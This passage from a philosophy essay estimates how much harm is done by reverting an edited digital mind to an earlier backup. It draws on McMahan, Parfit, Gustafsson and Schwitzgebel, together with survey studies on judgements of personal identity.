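A better rule counts only the strongest interest a person ever has in an event. It counts the twenty years once for each woman, and for the prenatal injury it counts the adult's strong interest instead of the fetus's weak one. It gives the stable edited self an interest of 27.5, even though she could hold it for only five days. When the engineer scrambles her on Friday, the rule still counts her stronger interest from Thursday.

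The rule has an uncomfortable consequence in the case of the engineer who makes a hundred deep edits and runs each for one second. On the life comparative account, he destroys 4,000 units. McMahan's discount would reduce this to about 138 if the hundred selves had newborn-like minds. But each starts with Iris's developed mind, so if they are all stable, the total is still about 2,750. A self might need longer than a second to have any interest in living on, but it is hard to say why, since a person in dreamless sleep has a strong interest in waking up even though she isn't thinking about her future. The total may still seem far too high, perhaps because so much of each self carries on in the mind that replaces it.

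### Years of experience in five days

So far, the edited self has had five days of experience in five calendar days. A digital mind could run faster or slower. If Iris ran a thousand times faster, the edited self would live through almost fourteen years between Monday and Saturday. She could spend a decade learning to compose and making friends with other fast minds. Her investments and her life story would then matter about as much as those of a human who had spent fourteen years on them. If Iris ran a thousand times slower, the edited self would experience only about seven minutes.

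We should judge a self's connection to its future by how much it will experience rather than by how much time will pass. The links that concern McMahan normally weaken over time, but this is because people forget things and change their minds as they live. A mind stored on a disk for ten years would come back with all its links intact.

If the edited self ran at a thousand times human speed, forty calendar years would contain 40,000 years of experience. If each is worth one unit, on the life comparative account she loses 40,000 units. But if her psychological links to her future weaken at a rate of 0.02 per year of experience, her time-relative interest in that future can't exceed 1/0.02 = 50 units, however long she would have lived. The discount therefore enormously reduces the loss of a very long future, but has little effect when a new self has only forty years of experience ahead of her.

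McMahan raises a similar question in a footnote. He imagines an infinite life with a tiny surplus of good every day and thinks its value surely wouldn't be infinite. He asks whether the fading of psychological links could explain this by itself, and leaves the question open. The answer depends on how much the overlapping chains count. If they count for a good deal, the weights on distant years need not fall towards zero. The limit of 50 units would then disappear, and a self that had existed for five days could again lose thousands of units.

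## How much of the edited self the restored mind carries on

The stable edited self has an interest of 27.5 units in living on, but that figure leaves out the restored mind that will replace her. After the light edit, the restored mind shares nearly all of her memories, friendships and convictions, and it has forty good years ahead. If those years are something like a future of her own, the reversion harms her much less.

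How much of the edited self the restored mind carries on depends partly on how the edited self affects it. The backup doesn't change while the edited self runs, so nothing she thinks or does during the week shapes what the restored mind remembers, believes or wants. If she misbehaves on Thursday and the engineer reverts her two days early, she affects when the restored mind starts, but not what is in it. The two minds resemble each other, as sisters do, because both descend from the backup.

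### A traveller and his replica

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a traveller in a similar position. A machine called the Teletransporter normally scans him, destroys his body and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. One day a new scanner records him without destroying him. He then learns that it has damaged his heart and that he will die within a few days. He talks to his replica, who promises to look after his children and finish the book he is writing.

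Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. The replica is on the main line, with forty years to live, and the man on Earth is on a branch line that will soon end. The backup corresponds to the scan, the edited self to the man on Earth, and the restored mind to the replica. One difference is that the man and his replica are alive at the same time, but the restored mind starts only when the edited self stops.

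Parfit argues that the man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, though most people think it is nearly as bad as ordinary death. The man and his replica are clearly two people, since neither feels it when the other pinches himself. But Parfit explains in *A Response* that the rational things to care about are links such as memory and character, and the man has these links to his replica. Parfit admits that he finds this hard to believe, and says the claim can also be turned around, so that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated. Someone who accepts his argument might therefore feel less attached to her own future instead of more attached to her replica's.

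The replica can finish the book because the man planned it before the scan. If the man thinks of a better ending on his way home from the cubicle, the replica won't know about it. Likewise, the restored mind won't know about anything the edited self has thought of since Monday, including her entire string quartet. Parfit therefore needs to show that losing the thoughts one has on a branch line is a minor matter.

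### The letter under the razor

Parfit shows this with a case that has happened to him, which Speaks quotes in full. Some sleeping pills cause amnesia. A person who takes one stays awake for an hour, but in the morning he remembers only the first half of that hour. During the second half-hour he is on a branch line. He remembers his past, but nobody will ever remember what he is thinking then.

If he solves a practical problem during this half-hour, deciding what to do won't be enough, as it normally would be, because by tomorrow he will have forgotten both the solution and the decision. He has to write himself a letter, as if to someone else, and leave it where he is bound to notice it. Parfit doesn't remember ever writing such a letter, but he once found one under his razor.

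Nobody finds the prospect of taking this pill terrifying. Speaks suggests that it would be only a little better to remember the lost half-hour, and likewise only a little better for the man on Earth if his replica remembered his last few days. Speaks considers the objection that the man overlaps with his replica, while the sleeper doesn't overlap with the person who wakes up. He answers with another of Parfit's cases, in which a student divides his mind for ten minutes during a physics exam, works on a different calculation in each half and then reunites them. That prospect isn't terrifying either, so the overlap can hardly matter much. The edited self and the restored mind don't overlap, so in this respect they are more like the sleeper and the person who wakes up.

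A sceptic will say that the sleeper is calm simply because he is the person who will wake up. Parfit can't accept this, since he thinks his argument from division has shown that identity isn't what matters. But if identity doesn't explain why the pill is harmless, some other link between the sleeper and the man who wakes up must. We then need to ask whether the edited self has the same link to the restored mind.

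### Chains that go back and then forward

The most obvious link between the edited self and the restored mind is their shared past. Both are continuous with the pre-edit mind, so perhaps they are continuous with each other. Anthony Brueckner raised this possibility as an objection to Parfit. In Parfit's My Division, each of the two people who wake up is continuous with the patient. If continuity carries over from one link to the next, they are also continuous with each other, although they go on to live separate lives.

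Parfit replies in *The Indeterminacy of Identity* (1993) that psychological continuity is transitive only in one direction of time. A chain of links may run entirely forward or entirely backward, but it may not go back to the patient and then forward to the other survivor. The only chain from the edited self to the restored mind goes back to Monday morning and then forward along the main line, so on Parfit's rule the two are not continuous with each other, though each is continuous with the pre-edit mind.

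This rule makes the sleeping pill look worse than it is. Gustafsson compares the pill with an old puzzle about an officer in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* While capturing a flag, the officer remembers a flogging he received as a boy. As an elderly general, he still remembers the flogging but has forgotten the flag and everything that followed. If memories are the only links that count, the only chain from the officer to the general goes back to the boy and then forward, and the same is true of the sleeper and the man who wakes up. Suppose that the sleeper, nearly an hour after swallowing the pill, learns either that it is one of Parfit's pills or that it is a deadly poison. The news about the poison is dreadful and the news about the sleeping pill hardly matters, yet they would be equally bad if only one-way chains of memory mattered.

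Allowing chains to change direction causes a problem in the case Gustafsson calls My Long Division, where the two survivors, Lefty and Righty, both live on for years. Lefty seems to have no reason to care about Righty's old age as he cares about his own. Yet the chain from Lefty back to the patient and forward to the elderly Righty contains at least as many links as the chain from the officer to the general. If the officer's chain is good enough, Lefty's should be too. The edited self's chain to the restored mind has the same shape as both, so we can't tell from its shape whether the reversion is more like taking a sleeping pill or like the death of one of the survivors.

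According to Gustafsson, Parfit held that a person on a short branch line has what matters in his relation to the long main line, but that two people on long branches don't have it in their relation to each other. Gustafsson finds this somewhat arbitrary, and Parfit agreed that it was hard to believe. On this view, if the engineer stops Iris's edited self on Saturday, the restored mind's forty years are about as good for her as her own survival. If he lets her run for another forty years on a second machine, the restored mind's life is no longer a substitute for hers. This has the strange result that stopping her is harmless because it is done early. It is also unclear whether five days would count as short if she ran so fast that she lived through fourteen years in them.

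*Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that Parfit's definitions commit him to "interbranch survival", in which what matters in survival holds between branches as well as along each one. This would help the edited self, but the paper presents it as a problem for Parfit. One possibility it raises is that the relation he describes no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by survival.

### Resemblance or dependence

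Links other than memory also count, and the restored mind has most of the lightly edited self's beliefs and desires. But it is hard to say what it takes for a belief to persist from one mind to another.

On one reading, the later mind only needs to have the same belief as the earlier one, so the restored mind carries on almost all of the lightly edited self, who loses only her love of music and her memories of five days. On the other reading, the later mind must have the belief because the earlier one had it. The restored mind then carries on nothing of the edited self, however similar they are, because it would be exactly the same if the engineer had never run her.

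The table applies both readings to the cases so far.

| Earlier mind | Later mind | How similar they are | Does the later mind depend on the earlier one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper after taking the pill | Same man next morning | Very | Yes, apart from the lost half-hour |
| Man on Earth | Replica on Mars | Very | No |
| Lightly edited self | Restored mind | Very | No |
| Deeply edited self | Restored mind | In memories, but hardly in values | No |

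The sleeper's brain preserves the love he feels for his wife just before he falls asleep, so he still loves her in the morning. The man on Earth also loves his wife, but his love during his last few days does nothing to cause the replica's. If this causal dependence matters, Parfit's comparison between the two cases fails, and so does any argument that the reversion is harmless because the pill is.

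It is hard to tell which reading Parfit accepted. He wrote that the man who wakes up will not be psychologically continuous with him as he is during the lost half-hour. This doesn't fit the view that resemblance is enough, because the two share nearly all their beliefs and desires. It doesn't fit the dependence reading either, because most of his beliefs during the half-hour help to cause the same beliefs in the morning. The remark makes sense only if Parfit was thinking of memories and new intentions and ignoring everything else.

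McMahan attributes the resemblance reading to Parfit's early work, but he adds in a note that, as far as he knows, Parfit never published the claim that no causal link is needed. Late in Parfit's life, McMahan argued to him that his theory shouldn't require causation, and Parfit replied in correspondence that he had come to agree. Gustafsson quotes a similar remark from 2008, in which Parfit says it is irrelevant how the continuity "is caused". In 1993 Parfit had said only that the relation could have *any* cause, which might still mean that it needs one. Parfit most likely changed his mind, so the older remark about the sleeping pill doesn't show what he finally believed.

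Each reading has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose that, by coincidence, a programmer in another country who has never heard of Iris builds a mind exactly like the edited self and starts it on Saturday afternoon. If resemblance is enough, the programmer's work makes deleting the edited self almost harmless. Now suppose that nobody edits Iris, and the engineer stops her and restores a backup he saved one second earlier. Nothing in the restored mind depends on what she thought during that second. On the dependence reading, she has no more of a future in the restored mind than in a stranger, so restoring the backup would be as bad for her as death, although most people would say she had lost only a second.

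One could try to avoid both results by counting resemblance only when it comes from a common origin. The stranger's creation would then not help the edited self, and the one-second backup would still preserve nearly everything about Iris. But Lefty and Righty also resemble each other because of a common origin, and it seemed that Lefty had no reason to care about Righty's old age as his own. Anyone who finds the one-second case more convincing must accept that Lefty has some reason to care, although that reason may weaken as the two men become less alike. This seems to me less implausible than treating the loss of a second as a death, but it means rejecting a judgement that many philosophers share.

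### The same brain, or the same machine

Even dependence may not be enough. Gustafsson imagines that Lefty publishes a philosophical paper that persuades the elderly Righty to adopt many of Lefty's most fundamental beliefs. Righty now has those beliefs because Lefty had them, but this gives Lefty no reason to care about Righty's future as his own. Similarly, the edited self could leave the restored mind a long letter that persuades it to love music. The restored mind would then love music because the edited self had, but the edited self would hardly have survived through the letter.

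Gustafsson concludes that links of this kind count only if they run through a continuously existing brain, and therefore that uploading a human mind to a computer might not preserve what matters, even if the upload were conscious. McMahan's same-brain condition is similar. It requires the parts of the brain that generate consciousness to be physically, functionally and organisationally continuous.

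Parfit would ask why the brain should have this special role. He compares replication to artificial eyes, which might one day give a blind woman exactly the visual experiences she used to have. Those experiences would be just as good, even if their abnormal cause meant that she wasn't really seeing. Gustafsson accepts that anyone who requires the normal cause must explain why it matters.

The simplest stand-in for Iris's brain is the hardware. If the engineer runs the backup on the machine that ran the edited self, the two minds use the same chips, but so would an unrelated mind he loaded next. The chips are physically continuous, but wiping one mind and loading another breaks the continuity of function and organisation that McMahan also requires.

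Treating the hardware as the brain also weakens the edited self's tie to her own future. Suppose the company moves its minds to different servers every night by copying each one and deleting the original. On this view, each move would replace a mind with a replica. On Saturday morning the edited self would have at most one day of her own left, worth about 0.003 units, instead of an interest of 27.5. If the engineer argued from this that he did her no harm, he would also have to say that deleting Iris after twenty years is just as trivial, because the pre-edit mind would also have had only a day to lose.

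The move could be more gradual. Parfit describes a wooden ship that people repair in harbour for fifty years until none of the original wood remains. It is still the same ship, because the replacement was gradual. Replacing Iris's processors one at a time while she was running would be much the same, whereas copying her whole state and restarting it elsewhere is closer to the Teletransporter. But it would be odd if the edited self's stake in the next forty years depended on which method the data centre used.

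A better stand-in is the unbroken run, in which each state of the mind directly produces the next, even if the mind changes chips. Moving between processors doesn't interrupt the run, so the edited self keeps her strong tie to her future, while the restored mind carries on none of her. This version has to allow for pauses, or every suspended mind would lose its future. Gustafsson's preferred view suggests a way to do this. He thinks that what matters is continuity of experience, and that it can hold across dreamless sleep. If it can also hold across a pause, the restored mind might continue the pre-edit mind, as though she had slept since Monday, but it still wouldn't continue the edited self.

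The requirement that continuity have its normal cause also applies to the edit. On the narrowest version of Parfit's theory of identity, continuity of character breaks if tampering directly with the brain produces a radical and unwanted change. The deep edit would be such a change if Iris hadn't wanted it. The deeply edited self would then also have lost much of her connection to the pre-edit mind, so a chain of connections back through Monday could do little to link her to the restored mind. Her links to her own future would be as strong as before.

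### The forgotten party

The economist Robin Hanson has written about a future society of "ems", emulations of human brains. An em might make a copy of itself to do a short job, then end the copy. Hanson compares the copy to a guest at a party who has taken a drug and knows she will remember nothing in the morning. We don't think the guest dies when the party ends. On this comparison, a copy near the end of its job should ask whether it wants to remember the job rather than whether it wants to die.

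The comparison has the same weakness as the one with the sleeping pill. An ordinary drug stops the guest from forming memories, but her brain the next morning still develops from her brain at the party. To match the copy's case, the drug would have to store a complete record of her brain from before the party and later return her brain to that state. If she had taken it halfway through a sentence, she would wake up and finish the sentence. Such a drug would be another way of restoring a backup, and it is not obvious that we should be as relaxed about it as we are about forgetting a party.

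Andrew Brennan, whom Gustafsson discusses, argued that a period of amnesia can be psychologically connected to the period after it if the later state of mind depends on the earlier one. In his example, an infection prevents a woman called Pamela from forming memories, yet her state of mind when she recovers still depends on her state of mind while she was ill. Gustafsson objects that the infection, not her thoughts, causes the gap in her memory. He adds that if we count every way in which her later mind depends on how her brain was working, we are really talking about the continuity of her brain. Whichever of them is right, the edited self's case differs from Pamela's, because no state of the restored mind depends on the edited self's thoughts and no process in the edited self continues in the restored mind.

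### Waking up with different values

The sleeper, the party guest and Pamela also wake up caring about the same things as before. This is the main difference between them and Iris, and it matters even if only resemblance counts.

Parfit's letter works because the man who finds it already wants to solve the same problem as the man who wrote it, and the letter tells him how. The replica on Mars is willing to finish the book for the same reason. Suppose the lightly edited self leaves a letter asking the restored mind to finish her quartet. The restored Iris, who has no particular love of music, might do it as a favour or put the letter in a drawer. But the edited self doesn't need a letter for most of what she cares about, because the restored Iris cares about it too. For example, the restored Iris will ring her oldest friend on Sunday without being asked.

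The deeply edited self can't rely on this. She might spend the week trying to give Iris's savings to a cause the restored mind thinks is foolish, and a letter explaining why would read as if a stranger had written it. Like Parfit's young Russian socialist, she might give the money away on Friday so that her successor can't keep it. The sleeper has no reason to take such precautions against the man who will wake up in his bed. Even Shriya, whom Schwitzgebel imagines losing five months when she is restored from an old backup, would probably wake up with most of her values.

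The choice between resemblance and dependence therefore matters most after the light edit, when it determines whether the restored mind carries on nearly all of the edited self or none of it. After the deep edit, the restored mind carries on, at best, the edited self's general abilities and her memories of the years before Monday. These are worth something to her, but she remembers Iris's oldest friend without caring much about her, so it may be little comfort that somebody else will remember the friend too.

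## Estimating the harm from the depth of the edit and the age of the backup

The reversion takes away the edited self's own future and leaves her, at best, with a partial stake in the restored mind's. On the time-relative interest account, the harm to her is the difference:

net harm = her interest in her own future − her interest in the restored mind's future

A stable edited self has an interest of 27.5 units in her own future, if she would have had forty good years and her links to them weaken by 2 per cent a year. To estimate her interest in the restored mind's future, let s be the share of her that the restored mind preserves, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Suppose her link to each year of the restored mind's life is s times as strong as her link to the same year of her own. If the two futures are equally good, then:

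net harm = 27.5 × (1 − s)

The table applies this to four cases, using invented shares. In the last column, each of the restored mind's years is worth 1.2 units instead of 1, perhaps because the edit made Iris less happy.

| Case | Share s | Harm if the futures are equally good | Harm if the restored life is 20 per cent better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any edit, on the dependence reading | 0 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
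| Light edit, reverted after five days | 0.98 | 0.6 | −4.8 (a gain) |
| Deep edit, reverted after five days | 0.4 | 16.5 | 14.3 |
| Light edit, reverted after ten years | 0.6 | 11 | 7.7 |

The first row uses the dependence reading, on which the restored mind preserves nothing of the edited self, and the other three use the resemblance reading. Even the smallest harm, 0.6 units, equals more than six months of good life.

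If the edited self lost 2 per cent of her links to the mind she was just after the edit each year, she would keep about 82 per cent of them after ten years, which suggests a share of about 0.8. The table uses 0.6 because she would also have gained ten years of memories, friendships and work that the backup doesn't contain. A share of 0.8 would halve the harm, to 5.5 units, and the theory doesn't determine which figure is right.

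The choice between the two readings changes the harm of reverting the light edit by a factor of fifty, but changes the harm of reverting the deep edit by less than a factor of two. If the engineer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the dependence reading is correct, his estimate for the light edit should be 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 27.5, or about 3.2 units, most of which comes from the dependence reading.

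On the resemblance reading, the formula removes the strange jump in the life comparative account, on which changing one more preference could turn a harmless reversion into the loss of forty years. Two edits that differ by one preference now have almost the same s. The formula also lowers the estimate of the harm done by the engineer who makes a hundred deep edits and runs each for one second. The total was about 2,750 units with no allowance for the restored mind. It is 1,650 with a share of 0.4, and would be 55 if the edits were light. The figure for deep edits may still seem far too high when the edited selves ran for only a hundred seconds in total.

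### When the restored life is better

If the restored mind's years are v times as good as the edited self's would have been, the formula becomes 27.5 × (1 − s × v). The reversion benefits her whenever s × v is greater than 1. If the restored life is 20 per cent better, s must be above about 0.83. Five days after the light edit, s is well above that threshold. After the deep edit, the restored life would have to be more than two and a half times as good to benefit her.

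On the life comparative account, an engineer who restored Iris to make her happier was right only if the edited self and the restored mind were the same individual. Here he can be right even if they are two individuals, as long as enough of the edited self carries on. Someone who thinks the edited self could benefit only from her own continued existence will reject this and set s at 0 whenever the two are distinct.

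The formula gives a more surprising result for an unstable edited self, whose character will change so fast that her interest in her own future is only about 2 units. The restored mind is stable. After a light edit, her interest in its future is 0.98 × 27.5, or about 27 units, so the reversion benefits her by 25 units. Even after a deep edit, it benefits her by 9 units, because the restored mind would stay more like her present self than her own future self would.

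This is suspiciously convenient for an engineer who built the instability into the edit. It also relies on the 2-unit figure, which ignores overlapping chains. If those chains matter much, the benefit shrinks or disappears. On the dependence reading, there is no benefit, and she loses the 2 units.

### What the estimate leaves out

A single figure for the share of the edited self's mind that survives also doesn't show how much the lost part matters to her. Her string quartet may be a tiny part of her mind and still be what she most wants to live for. If so, a restored mind may preserve 98 per cent of her, but the missing 2 per cent doesn't measure the importance of what she has lost. The estimate gives no extra weight to her wish to go on living or to the effort the reversion wastes. It covers only how much worse the reversion makes things for her, so it can't show whether the engineer wrongs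 her.

The formula also assumes that s is the same for every future year, but s could rise or fall over time. The restored Iris might take up music on her own in a few years, or the difference in ambition might lead her into a career that the edited self would have hated.

### Older and less accurate backups

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel varies the age of the backup for Shriya, an AI person who has not been edited. The backup is first five months old, then ten years, and finally thirty, so that a woman of thirty-five comes back as a child of five.

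In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Shriya agrees in July to give some lectures in China, but the Shriya restored from backup doesn't remember agreeing and dreads the trip. He thinks perhaps she should go if the backup is five months old, but maybe needn't if it is five years old, and presumably a restored child needn't. He also imagines firefighters who can save either two humans or Shriya and her partner, who have backups from seven months ago. He thinks the firefighters should probably save the humans, and asks whether this would change if the backups were ten years old. If it would, the natural explanation is that Shriya would have more to lose.

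He also considers inaccurate backups, which are like reversions of an edit because the restored mind differs from the one that stopped. He thinks small errors are acceptable, since people change in small, arbitrary ways from day to day. If the errors were huge, the new Shriya would merely resemble the old one. He concludes that survival in such cases seems to be a matter of degree, and that "same person" and "different person" describe it poorly.

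These cases support the claim that the harm grows smoothly as the backup gets older or less accurate. They give weaker support to the claim that death comes in degrees, but the formula doesn't depend on that. Someone could say that Shriya definitely died, or that she definitely didn't, and still accept that restoring her from an older backup is worse for her.

The version with the five-year-old also shows that the age of a backup is a poor guide to s. A constant loss of 2 per cent a year would leave a woman of thirty-five with about 55 per cent of her links to herself at five, which is far too high because children change much faster than adults. The restored child would also change quickly and soon lose much of what she shared with the woman who died. So Shriya has little stake in the child's future, even though the child may have thirty more years ahead of her than Shriya did.

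### Which changes people think matter most

Choosing s for an edit means deciding how much each kind of link counts. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies that asked people a related question and compared the effects of changing different parts of a mind.

In one study, 148 Americans read about Jim, who needs new brain tissue after a car accident. They rated the claim that he is still Jim after the operation, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average rating was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 when he lost either his memories or all his desires. It was 4.8 when he lost his moral conscience, the only average on the "disagree" side of the midpoint.

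Another study asked 209 people about pills that each remove one trait from a person. A further 79 imagined meeting a friend after forty years and finding that he had changed in various ways. Both groups rated how much each change affected who the person was, from 0 to 100 per cent. The table gives the averages.

| What changes | Pill removes a trait | Old friend has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 60.7 | 62.3 |
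| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Basic cognition, such as attention | not tested | 38.1 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |

The kind of memory mattered too. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53.4, while losing memories of commuting to work scored 21.7.

These percentages can't be shares of a self. If they were, a friend in the study of the old friend who became both racist (74.1) and cruel (70.6) would have lost more than his whole self. Needing glasses scored 30.5. If that meant losing 30 per cent of oneself, Iris would lose more than 8 units by being restored from a backup made before she needed a new camera. Two of the friend's changes, becoming ambitious (48.8) and coming to like classical music (35.6), are close to Iris's light edit, but hardly anyone would think that a friend who had come to like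 classical music had lost a third of himself.

The ranking is more useful. Suppose the deep edit replaces Iris's morality, personality and preferences but leaves her cognition, memory and perception alone. If all six kinds of trait count equally, the restored mind preserves half of the edited self, and the harm of the reversion is 13.8 units. Weighting the traits by the averages for the old friend lowers the share to 0.43 and raises the harm to 15.7. Leaving out perception, which has little to do with why people care about their futures, gives a share of 0.35 and a harm of 17.9. These results are all fairly close to the table's 16.5, but dividing the mind into different categories would give different numbers.

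### Families of people with dementia

People might react differently to a real change in someone they love than their ratings of an imaginary accountant suggest. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) therefore surveyed 248 people, recruited through online support groups, about a relative or friend with a neurodegenerative disease. Most described a spouse or partner. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement.

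Survey respondents rated how much the patient still seemed the same person underneath, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average ratings were 4.22 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia. The illnesses didn't differ significantly in how much they impaired daily life, so overall severity doesn't explain these differences.

Strohminger and Nichols then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each symptom predicted a perceived change of identity when the other symptoms stayed the same. Moral change had by far the largest coefficient, 0.73, meaning that a patient whose moral change was one standard deviation greater had, on average, a perceived identity change 0.73 standard deviations greater. Language problems had a coefficient of 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, moral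 change again predicted identity change, while the estimate for memory loss was positive but not statistically significant.

This is better evidence than the story about Jim, because these families had lived with real changes for about eight years on average. But the same volunteers rated both the patient's morality and identity. A wife who felt she had lost her husband might have described his character more harshly for that reason.

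The deep edit changes much the same things as frontotemporal dementia, so the study supports giving it a low s. The study also suggests that the edited self's intact factual memories don't raise s by much. But the relatives in the study were describing someone else. Strohminger and Nichols suggest in the earlier paper that losing all your memories might matter more to you than to your friends. A husband may reasonably care most about whether his wife is still kind to him. The formula requires the edited self's own stake in the restored mind's future, and she might care much more about her memories than he would.

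### Changes for the better and for the worse

Judgements of identity also depend on whether people approve of the change. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, gave 140 people a version of the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod through his frontal lobe in 1848. Some read about a kind man who became cruel, and others about a cruel man who became kind. They then gave their opinion on a scale from 1 (one man had changed) to 7 (the original man no longer existed). The average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

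Tobia found the same pattern with another 140 people, using Parfit's young Russian who expects to lose his socialist ideals. The average was 3.63 for the original story and 2.85 for a reversed version, in which a young man who wants to keep his land comes to favour giving it away. All four averages are on the "same person" side of the midpoint, so most of these readers probably didn't think anyone had ceased to exist.

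Tobia also discusses the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which something close to a reversion happens. Charlie, a man with an intellectual disability, becomes brilliant after an operation and then declines until he is much as he was at the start. Although the two changes are about the same size, readers tend to see the brilliant Charlie as the same man who had the operation, while his decline strikes some of them as a death.

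If s measures what two minds have in common, it can't depend on which of them people prefer. Tobia leaves open whether the direction of a change is relevant to identity. If it isn't, his results are a reason to distrust people's judgements about identity. People who say that Gage was "no longer Gage" may be exaggerating, as when someone says "I'm not myself today". If direction is relevant, a list of shared links leaves out something important. Adjusting s for direction could also count the same thing twice, because the formula already allows for how good the restored life is.

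The practical risk for the engineer is bias. If he thinks the edit made Iris cruel, he will tend to see the restored mind as a continuation of her, and so underestimate what the edited self loses. If he thinks the edit made her kinder, he will tend to see the reversion as a kind of death. This bias can affect decisions as well as descriptions. In *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, Tobia reports an experiment about a research volunteer called John, who asks the researchers to destroy his data after brain surgery reverses his character. Participants were more willing to treat him as John, and therefore to let him have the data destroyed, when he had become kind than when he had become cruel.

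### How much people care about a changed future self

Studies of patience come closer to what the weights are supposed to measure, because they test how much people care about their own futures. *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (Bartels and Urminsky 2011) defines connectedness as the proportion of a person's defining psychological features that she believes will persist. This is nearly the same as s on the resemblance reading, except that s doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

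In one of five studies, 141 university students read about the effects of graduating a week or two before their own graduation. Some read that it radically changes a person's core identity, and the rest read that core identity hardly changes. The students then made a series of choices between a $120 gift card in a week and a card worth up to $240 in a year, knowing that they might win one of their choices. Those who had read that their identity would change were less willing to wait. In another of the studies, people who already felt more connected to their future selves made more patient choices three weeks later.

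Earlier evidence was mixed. *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, by Bartels and Rips, describes a study by Shane Frederick that found almost no relation between patience and how similar people expected their future selves to be. Bartels and Rips found a relation in their own five studies. In three of them, participants chose when fictional characters should receive benefits and costs. Some characters were going to have a life-changing experience, such as a religious conversion, and participants preferred to give them the benefits before the change and the costs after it.

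This is roughly how people would behave if they discounted the future as McMahan suggests, but it doesn't show that they are right to discount a changed future self. A smoker may feel little connection to the man of seventy who will have his lungs, but most of us think the smoker should care about him anyway. Another problem is that the experiment varied only what the students believed about change. Bartels and Urminsky gave the two groups different things to read, but graduation presumably changed both groups about equally. If the edited self's stake in the restored mind depended on her beliefs in this way, the engineer could reduce the harm of the reversion by telling her on Friday that people hardly change.

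### From survey answers to weights

McMahan can't ignore this evidence, since his own argument relies on how people react to cases such as the Cure. The surveys suggest that a formula that counted every memory and value equally would miss what most people care about, and that the depth of an edit depends more on which traits it changes than on how many.

The weights may also vary with the person judging. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, people who score higher on a measure of mild psychopathic traits give less extra weight to moral change when they judge identity, and some give it no extra weight. If the deep edit made Iris less empathetic, the edited self might sincerely say that morality was never an important part of her. The restored mind would disagree, and the engineer couldn't use a survey to determine whose weights to use.

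*The Moral Self and Moral Duties* summarises a more general objection from Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom, that these studies confuse being the same person with being similar. Urminsky and Bartels reply that the number of features two selves share isn't always the best predictor of whether people see them as continuous. The objection matters less for estimating s than for deciding whether Iris survives, because on the resemblance reading, the right kind of similarity is what counts.

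On the dependence reading, the surveys hardly help, because none of them describes a person who is stopped and replaced from an earlier copy. Jim's surgeons replace only part of his brain, and the patients with dementia have changed gradually from the people they used to be. A more relevant study would ask people to imagine being the edited self and say how much pain they would accept on Friday to prevent the reversion. It could also compare a restored backup with a mind that is just as similar to the edited self but developed from it. If people would accept far more pain to avoid the backup, that would be some evidence for the dependence reading, though they might be wrong to care about the difference.

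## The claims of the pre-edit mind, the edited self and the restored mind

Resemblance is symmetric, so if the restored mind preserves only 40 per cent of the edited self after the deep edit, the edited self preserved only about 40 per cent of Iris as she was on Monday morning. A permanent deep edit would therefore harm the pre-edit mind about as much as the reversion harms the edited self. Each would lose a future of her own and get the future of someone who hardly shares her values. Anyone who objects to the reversion on these grounds should object just as strongly to a permanent deep edit.

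In *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, Hawkins (2019) calls a change radical if it alters several of a person's core values or a deeper feature of her psychology, such as her personality. By this definition, the deep edit and its reversal are both radical. The light edit probably isn't, because Iris keeps her friendships and convictions.

### The Cure and its antidote

The Cure, the life-saving treatment that causes total amnesia and a new character, shows how much a person might lose through a radical change. In McMahan's full version, in *The Ethics of Killing*, the disease causes no pain or disability, and the young patient would live up to five more years without the treatment and about sixty with it. Treated patients almost always go on to live long and happy lives. McMahan also stipulates that her years after the treatment would, on their own, be better than her entire life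 without it.

McMahan expects most people to doubt that taking the treatment is wise, and many to be deeply opposed. He thinks this is because the sixty years are "too much like someone else's future". On his view of identity, the patient would survive and the years would be hers, but her later self would be a stranger to her present self. It may be rational for her to choose the five years instead. He accepts that a reader who would strongly want the treatment may doubt that psychological links matter in this way.

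The patient's choice implies that she discounts the years after the treatment very heavily. If five years at nearly full weight are worth more to her than sixty of those years, each of the sixty must have a weight below about 5/60, or 0.08. The deep edit is less drastic because Iris keeps her memories. With a share of 0.4, sixty years as the edited self would be worth about 24 units to her, so she should accept a deep edit if she were dying and it would save her. But Iris isn't dying, and the edit replaces forty good years of her own without saving her from anything. Someone who would take the Cure can still think that a permanent deep edit would harm Iris.

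Suppose the patient takes the Cure, and five days later a doctor offers her an antidote. It would restore her old memories and character, erase the new ones and leave her free of the disease. Her former self would have been delighted. But on McMahan's explanation, which doesn't depend on which character came first, her current self has the same reason to refuse the antidote that her former self had to refuse the Cure.

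The engineer might reply that the edit made Iris a better person. McMahan accepts that an improvement can be good for someone even if she did nothing to bring it about. He thinks a moral or religious conversion weakens the unity of a life only slightly, and that the gain may outweigh this. But if gene therapy suddenly made someone like a god, he doesn't find it obvious that the change would be in her time-relative interest. The same doubt applies on Saturday if the engineer thinks he is restoring the better of two characters.

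The symmetry fails if the later mind must depend on the earlier one. The edited self has her memories because Iris had them, so she carries on part of the pre-edit mind, but the restored mind carries on nothing of the edited self. Undoing even a light edit would then do far more harm than making it. In his later essay, McMahan also requires both states to belong to the same working brain. He is less strict in the book, where he allows that it may be reasonable to care about a replica's future as one's own.

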